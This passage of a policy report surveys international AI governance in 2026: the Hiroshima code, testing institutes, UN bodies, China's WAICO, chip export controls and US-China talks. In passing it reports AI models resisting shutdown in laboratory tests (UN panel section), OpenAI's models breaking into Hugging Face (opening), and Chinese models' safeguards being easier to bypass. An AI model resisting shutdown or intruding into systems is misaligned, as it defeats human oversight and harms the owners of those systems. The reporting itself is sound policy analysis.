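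In the summer of 2026, according to Brando Benifei, the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had published a report under the Hiroshima code the previous year, and the code's fourth action covers incident reporting, but the code had not given European officials a reliable warning. It may still be useful as a draft for binding rules, much as California's legislators made publishing safety frameworks a legal duty after some developers had already begun doing so.

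### Japan's Friends Group

Japan has used the Hiroshima process to gain influence well beyond the G7. In May 2024 it launched the Friends Group, a voluntary association of governments that support the process. The group had 66 members by March 2026, when it met in Tokyo. Representatives of 34 attended, according to the *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Nine members sent ministers, including four from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia).

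Members do not have to adopt the code or pass any law. *Action Plan 2026* (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026) lists voluntary projects, mostly workshops, training courses and websites. Thailand is to host a workshop on AI policy with the OECD, and the World Bank and Japan are to run an "AI Academy".

The most practically promising project is a comparison, led by Japan and Singapore, of the Hiroshima code with ASEAN's AI guidelines. It could produce interoperability, meaning arrangements that let a company meet different countries' rules without repeating work. If both texts require a record of simulated attacks, a company could prepare one record for both, but governments would still have to agree to accept it. The OECD warns that a Hiroshima report does not count as compliance with any other framework.

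Japan combines this work on rules with industrial policy. The *ASEAN-Japan Co-Creation Initiative for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, proposed in October 2025, covers joint AI projects, help with strategies and laws, training, and models for local languages. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan, ASEAN agree to cooperate on AI development* (2026) reports that Japanese and ASEAN ministers agreed in Hanoi in January 2026 to work together on new models and on preparing laws.

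The strategy suits a country without a frontier developer. A government writing its first AI law needs examples and trained officials, and Japan offers both without requiring it to copy a European regulation or buy an American system. Japanese companies may also find it easier to sell in countries whose rules resemble Japan's. But the Friends Group has little direct power over frontier models because most members have no company that makes them.

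Japan also works with individual governments. In April 2026 it agreed with France to cooperate on AI safety, security and training for other countries, and to begin a high-level dialogue, according to *AI Diplomacy* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Japan has a similar dialogue with India.

### The G7 and the Council of Europe convention

After 2023 the G7 focused more on spreading AI. At the Kananaskis summit in Canada in June 2025, leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity" and launched a plan to increase AI adoption that relied on the Hiroshima process to build trust. According to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the American advocacy group CAIDP, ministers in Montréal asked the OECD that December to make companies' reports easier to understand. The launch of version 2.0 in Paris in May 2026 continued this work, but none of these steps made the code compulsory.

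The Council of Europe's AI convention could create firmer obligations. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. The convention requires governments to ensure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments have more freedom in how they address risks from other companies, and the convention does not cover national security.

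The EU and the United States, then under President Biden, signed the convention on 5 September 2024, and Japan signed on 11 February 2025. Signing expresses support, but the treaty binds only those that ratify it. None of the three had ratified it by June 2025, when CAIDP urged G7 leaders to do so, arguing that voluntary promises would not give people enough legal protection. Ratification would require the least change from the EU, which already has the AI Act, and would be the largest political shift for the United States, where the Trump administration opposes much of the regulation that the treaty's supporters want.

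### The network of testing institutes

In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to connect their government bodies that test AI. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The new name omits "safety", as does the American institute's new name. According to the UK government, the change reflected a sharper focus on the science of measuring AI.

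Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have carried out three joint tests. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. The network explains that each team recorded choices such as how much randomness it allowed in the answers, to see how they affected the results. Governments that get different scores for the same model need to know whether the model or the testing method is responsible.

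The second test examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third examined the risk that AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Singapore, Japan and Britain led both tests. The United States is not listed as a participant in either, although it remains a member of the network. The network's first guide to good practice, from July 2026, still builds on a document from the US agency NIST.

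That guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), explains how to choose an automated test, draw out a model's full ability and record the results. It does not cover attempts to defeat safeguards, tests of agents, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. These tests matter most for the risks described in the four governments' strategies. The institutes plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

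Governments need common evaluation methods before they can accept one another's results, because the EU has little reason to trust a Japanese evaluation that it could not reproduce. But common methods do not oblige an institute to warn the others when it finds something alarming, so Japan's AI Safety Institute depends on what foreign governments and companies choose to tell it about incidents abroad.

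### American exports and allied sovereignty

In the third part of its Action Plan, the Trump administration proposes that allies cooperate by buying American technology. It argues that too many international bodies, including the G7 and the OECD, have promoted burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct".

Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips and servers, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. In return for access to this technology, the administration expects allies to match American export controls. The Action Plan raises the possibility of tariffs, and of controls on foreign goods made with American technology, if allies sell rivals products that American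 companies are barred from selling them.

A complete package of American AI technology could be the quickest way for a country with few chips or engineers to get a working system. The US administration also argues that countries would otherwise buy from China. But a country that bought every part from American suppliers would find it hard to switch, especially once its officials had trained on the system and stored their data there.

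Japan tries to reconcile this with its "open" AI sovereignty by dividing up the work with like-minded countries. According to its Cabinet Office, Japan wants to work with them to secure "the autonomy of the entire ecosystem from minerals to software". Japan can therefore buy American chips and models while supplying semiconductor equipment and materials that Americans need. In October 2025, Japan and the United States signed a technology agreement that supports both countries' AI exports. Japan also wants to sell AI infrastructure in developing countries, where it could join an American package or compete with it.

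The EU has made a similar compromise, accepting dependence on American chips so that it can build more of its own models and applications. In a joint trade statement with the United States in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. Two months later, the Commission's Apply AI strategy encouraged public bodies to buy European AI, particularly open-source systems.

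The Japanese and EU approaches both make sense as long as the United States keeps selling to them. If it stopped, neither could quickly replace American chips. A full American AI package fits poorly with either one's idea of sovereignty, but separate parts can fit well if the buyer can replace them.

### Who learned of the cryptography flaws

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the affected algorithms.

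American officials had issued a public warning three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The new findings do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that the US also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

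The companies' statement mentions only the US government. It remains unclear what Japan and the EU were told, and when. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot work out how much of a head start the US government had.

It made sense to tell few people, because every additional recipient increases the risk of a leak and the NSA has the expertise to judge such a finding. Britain probably heard because of its long intelligence partnership with the United States, not because of any agreement on AI. Neither Japan nor the EU belongs to that partnership. Anthropic had also planned to notify the U.S. government first in a related situation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes the company's promise to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than Anthropic's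 basic level of protection.

But Japanese and European banks, hospitals and ministries rely on much of the same cryptography. They can follow the NSA's public advice without knowing the details, which limits the harm from being left out. However, a government that does not know which algorithms are weak cannot easily decide which systems to fix first. Japan's government had set a target of around 2035 for moving to post-quantum cryptography, according to a March 2026 report by CRYPTREC, its cryptography evaluation project. Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to move their own systems by the middle of 2027.

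None of the arrangements among allies clearly required anyone to tell Japan or the EU sooner. The Hiroshima code recommends sharing information with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate", and the companies could reasonably argue that telling the US government was enough. The institutes' network develops testing methods and has no public procedure for emergency warnings. The EU's AI Act might not have helped, because the models were unreleased and the discovery was not an attack. Japan's proposed AI bill would make companies report serious harm, but would not cover a weakness found in a laboratory before it caused any.

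## The United Nations, the AI summits and China's new organisation

The G7 and the network of testing institutes leave out most countries, including China. Other forums are open to far more states, and the four governments want different things from them. American officials use them to promote American technology and oppose anything that resembles global regulation. Chinese officials want developing countries to have more access to AI and more say over its rules, with China leading the effort. The EU wants governments to work from the same scientific evidence. Japan takes part in the summits and the UN process but has put more effort into the Hiroshima AI Process.

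### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with a focus on frontier models. All four governments and 25 other countries endorsed the closing declaration. They agreed that deliberate misuse or problems of control could cause serious risks, especially in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, according to *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration*, a summary by the British trade association ADS. They also saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

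At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments gave innovation and inclusion the same priority as safety. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the main text, the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a second statement the next day (Australia's Department of Industry, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). China signed neither, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI was among sixteen companies that promised to publish plans for handling severe risks.

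France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) applies only to civilian uses of AI. Its five themes, listed in Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025), were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. China was among the 58 countries that signed the statement. EU member states had unanimously approved the EU's endorsement before the summit began, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign. In his Paris speech, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation.

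India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and organisations adopted the declaration, and that the week produced more investment than binding commitments. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* puts the number at 91. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, lists seven pillars, only one of which is "Secure and trusted AI". The others include access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills.

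| Text | Japan | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Millennium Post's *AI for All* lists all four governments among the endorsers of the New Delhi declaration, but their signatures are weak evidence of their policies. The day before the declaration appeared, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). He could still endorse the declaration because it was voluntary. Instead of global governance, he offered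 what American officials call "real AI sovereignty", meaning that each country would build its own AI on American technology, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026).

The change of government in Washington and the growing number of countries taking part both help to explain why safety lost its prominence. Governments with few AI engineers and little computing power have more immediate worries than frontier models that resist correction.

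The summits still produce some work on safety. The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2026), which grew out of the Bletchley summit, reviews the evidence but does not recommend policies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired it, and more than 30 countries and organisations, including China, Japan and the EU, nominated its advisers.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

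In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue. It did so by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel's 40 experts review research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and publish a report every year. At the Dialogue, governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss safety, the needs of poorer countries and how to make national rules compatible. Neither body can make rules for a government or a company.

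The consensus did not last. The United States spoke out against the Dialogue in the Security Council the day before its official launch in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

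The members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They include two Americans, two Chinese, one Japanese and ten people from EU countries. The chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Ukraine abstained in the vote because it objected to the Russian member, saying he or she had close links to a state-owned bank. Britain urged the panel to publish its rules for using evidence and settling disagreements, which would help outsiders judge its independence.

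The panel published its first findings on 1 July in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. It also cited a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and the panel concluded that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems do not yet exist. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

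Specialists already knew these findings, but they matter politically because scientists from the United States, China and Russia put their names to them, although members did not have to endorse every point. The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which makes the evidence easier for rival governments to accept but also easier to ignore. The central difficulty, as the panel itself noted, is that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The panel's first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), and it plans shorter briefs in the meantime.

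The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 170 countries were represented, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of the Dialogue and summarises a private discussion among experts later that month. Some of the experts saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract.

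The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that the summits' shift towards access reflects what many governments want as well as American pressure. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

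### Why the four support or resist the UN

The American delegate told the General Assembly in February that the two bodies were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and not "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She has a reasonable concern, since negotiations among 193 governments are slow and some of those governments would like international approval for controlling what their citizens read. But a two-day discussion and a panel that cannot recommend policies do not regulate anything. The American argument is stronger as a warning about what the UN might do later. The administration still sent an adviser to Geneva, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty.

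The EU supports the panel because it thinks the political debate has outpaced the evidence. In EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the Commission official Roberto Viola argues that governments are basing decisions on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure, and warns of a race to the bottom. The EU also has a practical interest, because the AI Act would burden European companies less if other countries drew similar conclusions from the same evidence. Viola mentions the need to share information about frontier AI quickly across borders, but neither UN body has a procedure for doing so.

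China wants capacity-building to be the panel's "core issue". At the Dialogue, its ambassador Jia Guide called the UN the main channel for AI governance and defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without being "coerced into taking sides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026)). China usually works with the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, in UN debates, so it can expect more support there than in a small group of rich democracies. The emphasis on capacity-building also draws attention away from the harder question of what Chinese and American developers should do about their most dangerous models.

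Japan has been less vocal. American allies in Europe and Asia generally voted for the panel, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). After the vote, Australia, Canada and South Korea joined an EU statement welcoming the panel, but Japan did not. Yutaka Matsuo, who has chaired the Japanese government's expert council on AI, sits on the panel. Japan's caution makes sense because it relies on the United States for security and frontier models. It can also reach many of the same developing countries through the Hiroshima Friends Group, without a vote that would divide it from Washington.

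### Autonomous weapons

The summits have largely left military AI to other forums. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. Experts have two years to write the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The conference did not decide whether the text would be legally binding.

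The United States had proposed a slower, five-year process ending in a non-binding agreement. Tanner and colleagues note that in June Trump had also ordered that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons be updated within 90 days. The American position would leave the Pentagon free to revise its rules as the technology changes.

China has long supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defines them narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it listed several features of such weapons, including that nobody could stop them after launch. A drone that its operator could recall would therefore not be banned. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that work without any human involvement. The EU has called for human control over the use of force, but defence policy belongs to its member states, and they disagree about how strict the rules should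 be. Austria, for example, has campaigned for a treaty.

The talks work by consensus, so the United States, Russia or China could each block a text it disliked. Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision therefore commits states only to negotiate, and they have yet to settle the hardest question, which is whether the result will be binding.

### China's new organisation

China is also building its own organisation. On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai. The same day, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which covers infrastructure, data, open-source software, energy and technical standards. The plan promises to help developing countries in "truly accessing and utilizing AI" (quoted in Chatham House, *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, 2026). It also calls for risk assessments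 and for countries to share information about AI safety threats. The plan is not binding, and it does not set a level of risk at which a developer should hold back a model.

President Xi Jinping took the proposal to a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). Besides China, the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia.

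Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). That made 37 members, none of them from the G7 or the EU. India, which hosted the February summit, is not a member either. A Chinese official privately told Chatham House's researchers that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly.

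SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes how the organisation is meant to work. A Council of members takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups, and any state may apply to join. WAICO has three tasks:

- building capacity through training, joint research and the exchange of technology and policy experience
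- matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting open-source projects
- helping the UN carry out its development goals and the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel and the Dialogue

WAICO is outside the UN system, although its founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave it some legitimacy by attending the signing. He called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

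Xi also announced that over five years China will offer 5,000 training places to developing countries, open AI centres with regional groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and provide a weather-warning system to 30 countries, according to a summary by Caixin Global (2026). Officials at the conference released separate action plans on AI cooperation and ethics (China Daily, *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note*, 2026).

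### Does WAICO fill a gap?

China's first argument is that poorer countries lack access to AI, and the evidence for this is strong. If the United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, all other countries share the remaining 10%. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) also describes advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities as concentrated in those two countries.

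The claim that existing institutions do not close the gap is only partly true. More than 20 countries, including China, already belong to a UN network for AI training, and Guterres has promised a proposal for a development fund. Japan offers courses through the Hiroshima Friends Group. These programmes are small compared with the need, so there is room for another donor. This is a reason to provide more money and teachers, but doing so would not necessarily require a new organisation.

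China also has to show that WAICO will achieve more than China could by itself, which is the weakest part of its case so far. The Chinese government, not WAICO's Council, promised the 5,000 places, which amount to 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak research institute, Veronika Blablová sees WAICO mostly as a container for China's existing work with individual countries. Little is known about its funding. Some of the experts quoted by Tanner and colleagues called WAICO an "optics exercise" and argued that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models.

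China gives WAICO's members practical help through AI models they can download. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded nearly a billion times, according to Chatham House, and a university in Nairobi or Jakarta can adapt one without a foreign company's permission. But Chatham House also cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. If Beijing restricted downloads, it would withdraw the most useful thing it offers WAICO's members.

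### Does WAICO build a rival bloc?

Critics point to the membership, which includes Russia, Belarus, Iran and Venezuela but no Western power. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, whose country is at war with Russia, a founding member, sees an attempt to rally developing countries around China's model of governance (*Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative* (2026)). One Chinese research institute that supports WAICO also describes rival paths, an open, inclusive one led by WAICO and an American one of export controls and closed groups, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026).

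However, many members also work with the other side. Kenya belongs to the network of AI testing institutes alongside the United States, Japan and the EU. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia sent ministers to Japan's Hiroshima meeting in March and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, in June and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. These governments appear to be accepting offers from both sides, though they would have to give some of them up in a strict bloc.

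The charge that WAICO puts sovereignty before safety is better supported. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues in the CEIAS collection that China's idea of "cyber sovereignty" means accepting each state's control of information. He worries that by training officials and setting standards, WAICO could gradually make Chinese practice seem normal, and that its members would then promote it elsewhere, though he does not expect WAICO to replace other institutions. His concern is plausible because China's own chatbot rules protect the Party's political line.

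The UN Charter also protects sovereignty, though, and the American delegate invoked it when she opposed the scientific panel. Sovereignty would conflict with safety if WAICO members used it to refuse outside tests or keep serious incidents secret. WAICO could also improve safety. Blablová points to studies finding that the safeguards of some leading Chinese models are easier to bypass than those of comparable Western ones. If members that depend on those models demanded better testing, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to provide it.

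WAICO was still settling its leadership when SESEC described it soon after the signing. Both accounts of WAICO predict what it will do with money, standards and votes, so its first decisions will be better evidence for judging them than its founding texts.

| Decision | Would support China's account | Would support the critics' account |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Published sums for training and computing power, shared out by need | Money that members can spend only with Chinese suppliers |
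| Training | Courses that cover American, European and Chinese systems | Courses that teach only Chinese models and Chinese content rules |
| Safety | Joint tests and incident reports that include Chinese models | A right to refuse evaluation on grounds of sovereignty |
| Leadership | Senior posts and real votes for other members; G7 observers admitted | Chinese officials running the Secretariat and drafting its standards |
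| The UN | Joint projects with the UN training network | Members voting together to weaken the UN panel or human rights language |

The safety row deserves the most weight. China could offer generous training whether it wanted to help poorer countries or recruit them, so the training alone would not show which it intended. Letting Kenyan or Brazilian evaluators publish unflattering results about a Chinese model would have a downside for Beijing, and a government interested only in influence would be unlikely to allow it.

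## Export controls and direct talks between the United States and China

The United States and China also deal with each other directly on AI, outside the UN and WAICO. Since 2022 the US government has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and open a channel for serious incidents. The Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again on 16 November. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and discussed AI safety.

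### What the chip controls restrict

Developers train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most powerful ones to China, and it normally refused to grant one.

The rules rely mainly on total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Chips that score 4,800 or more need an export licence. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training in 2023, scores nearly 16,000. The first version of the rules also counted how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, which computed just as fast as the H100 but had slower connections, and sold it to China legally. DeepSeek trained one of its best-known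 models on H800s. The Commerce Department closed that loophole in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

Other rules cover the fast memory that AI chips need and the machines that make advanced chips. These rules may matter more in the long run than the limits on the chips themselves, because a country with good enough machines could make its own chips.

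### Looser rules, then tighter ones

Trump's policy on chips for China has changed several times. In April 2025 his administration required licences for the H20 too. It reversed that decision in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal on Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the Commerce Department's measure, if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

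Under a January 2026 rule, the US Commerce Department now considers applications to export chips like Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, exports to China may not exceed half of what the seller supplies to American customers, and military users are excluded. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify.

Supporters of the H200 decision argued that it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. Critics replied that those developers lacked computing power most of all. Few of the chips reached China, so neither effect had time to appear. In September, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that the licensed chips were still not reaching China. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke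 of a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Commerce Department's November restrictions cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent time on chips they cannot import. Bessent said that remote access had been "curtailed". Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the restrictions among the threats to the improvement in relations.

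### China's countermeasures

China refines most of the world's rare earths, which gives it a way to retaliate. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. In October it announced much broader controls, under which some foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to sell products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. These rules resembled American export controls, which also cover foreign goods made with American technology.

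The two governments then eased their restrictions together. China suspended its October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The Chinese suspension and the tariff truce were both due to end on 10 November 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The leaders extended the tariff truce until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

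China has also discouraged its own companies from buying American chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had "backdoors" that would let someone track it or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that it did. Chinese officials also had an economic motive, because Huawei competes with Nvidia for orders.

### What Washington asks of Japan and the Netherlands

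The American controls on chipmaking machines would fail if China could buy the same machines elsewhere. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest features on chips. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Dutch government had licensed the sale of one to a Chinese customer in 2018 but let the licence lapse after American pressure. ASML never shipped the machine. Tokyo Electron and other Japanese companies make equipment for coating, etching and cleaning chips. After American pressure, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands began requiring them that September for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which use an older technology than extreme ultraviolet, and extended its list a year later.

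American officials have also asked both governments to restrict spare parts and maintenance for machines already in China, and the Action Plan calls for controls on components as well as complete machines. Maintenance is especially contentious because chipmaking machines need regular service, so a ban on servicing would gradually reduce a Chinese factory's existing capacity, which a ban on new sales leaves intact.

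Japan and the Netherlands have reasons to hesitate over tighter export controls. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 and around two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's in the year to March 2025, and this revenue helps pay for research on the next generation of machines. The United States can claim authority over foreign equipment that contains American technology, but when it extended that claim in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which have controls of their own. The exemption is a reward for cooperating, and the Action Plan's references to tariffs and wider controls imply that the United States could withdraw it.

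### Have the controls worked?

China has much less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

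Comparing two sites exaggerates the national gap if Chinese companies spread their chips over more sites. The UN panel estimates that, among the largest AI supercomputers, China has a fifth of the American total. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The controls on machines probably explain part of the gap, because Chinese factories have to make advanced chips without ASML's best equipment. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. But the gap would exist even without controls, because Nvidia had a long lead before 2022. Since 2025, some of the gap has also come from China's reluctance to buy what it is allowed to buy. Smuggling narrows the gap. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced it had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth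 of Nvidia chips.

The controls have had less effect on Chinese models, which are only some months behind the leading American ones. Computing power also determines how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run, so a shortage may hurt more as companies deploy millions of AI agents.

Chinese commentators argue that further restrictions will only push their companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). A Chinese developer that cannot count on Nvidia does have good reason to help Huawei improve. Bessent responds that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. He was defending his government's policy, but the Epoch AI estimate supports him for 2026. The two positions are compatible, because controls can delay China by several years and still leave it with a stronger chip industry. Whether that outcome benefits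 the United States depends on how much the delay matters.

### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese diplomats complained about American restrictions. The two governments announced no agreement and did not meet again in that format. In November 2024, however, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which was narrow enough for them to understand it in the same way.

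Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. According to Stan, talks there on guardrails ended with nothing signed. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes only "uncertain promise" in the new channels for consultation, while a centre at Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework. The rivalry had softened little by early September, when Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026) in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*.

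On 20 September, less than two weeks after that report, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc reports that Bessent presented this as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty. The Americans had also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the talks excluded controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue China had most wanted to reopen.

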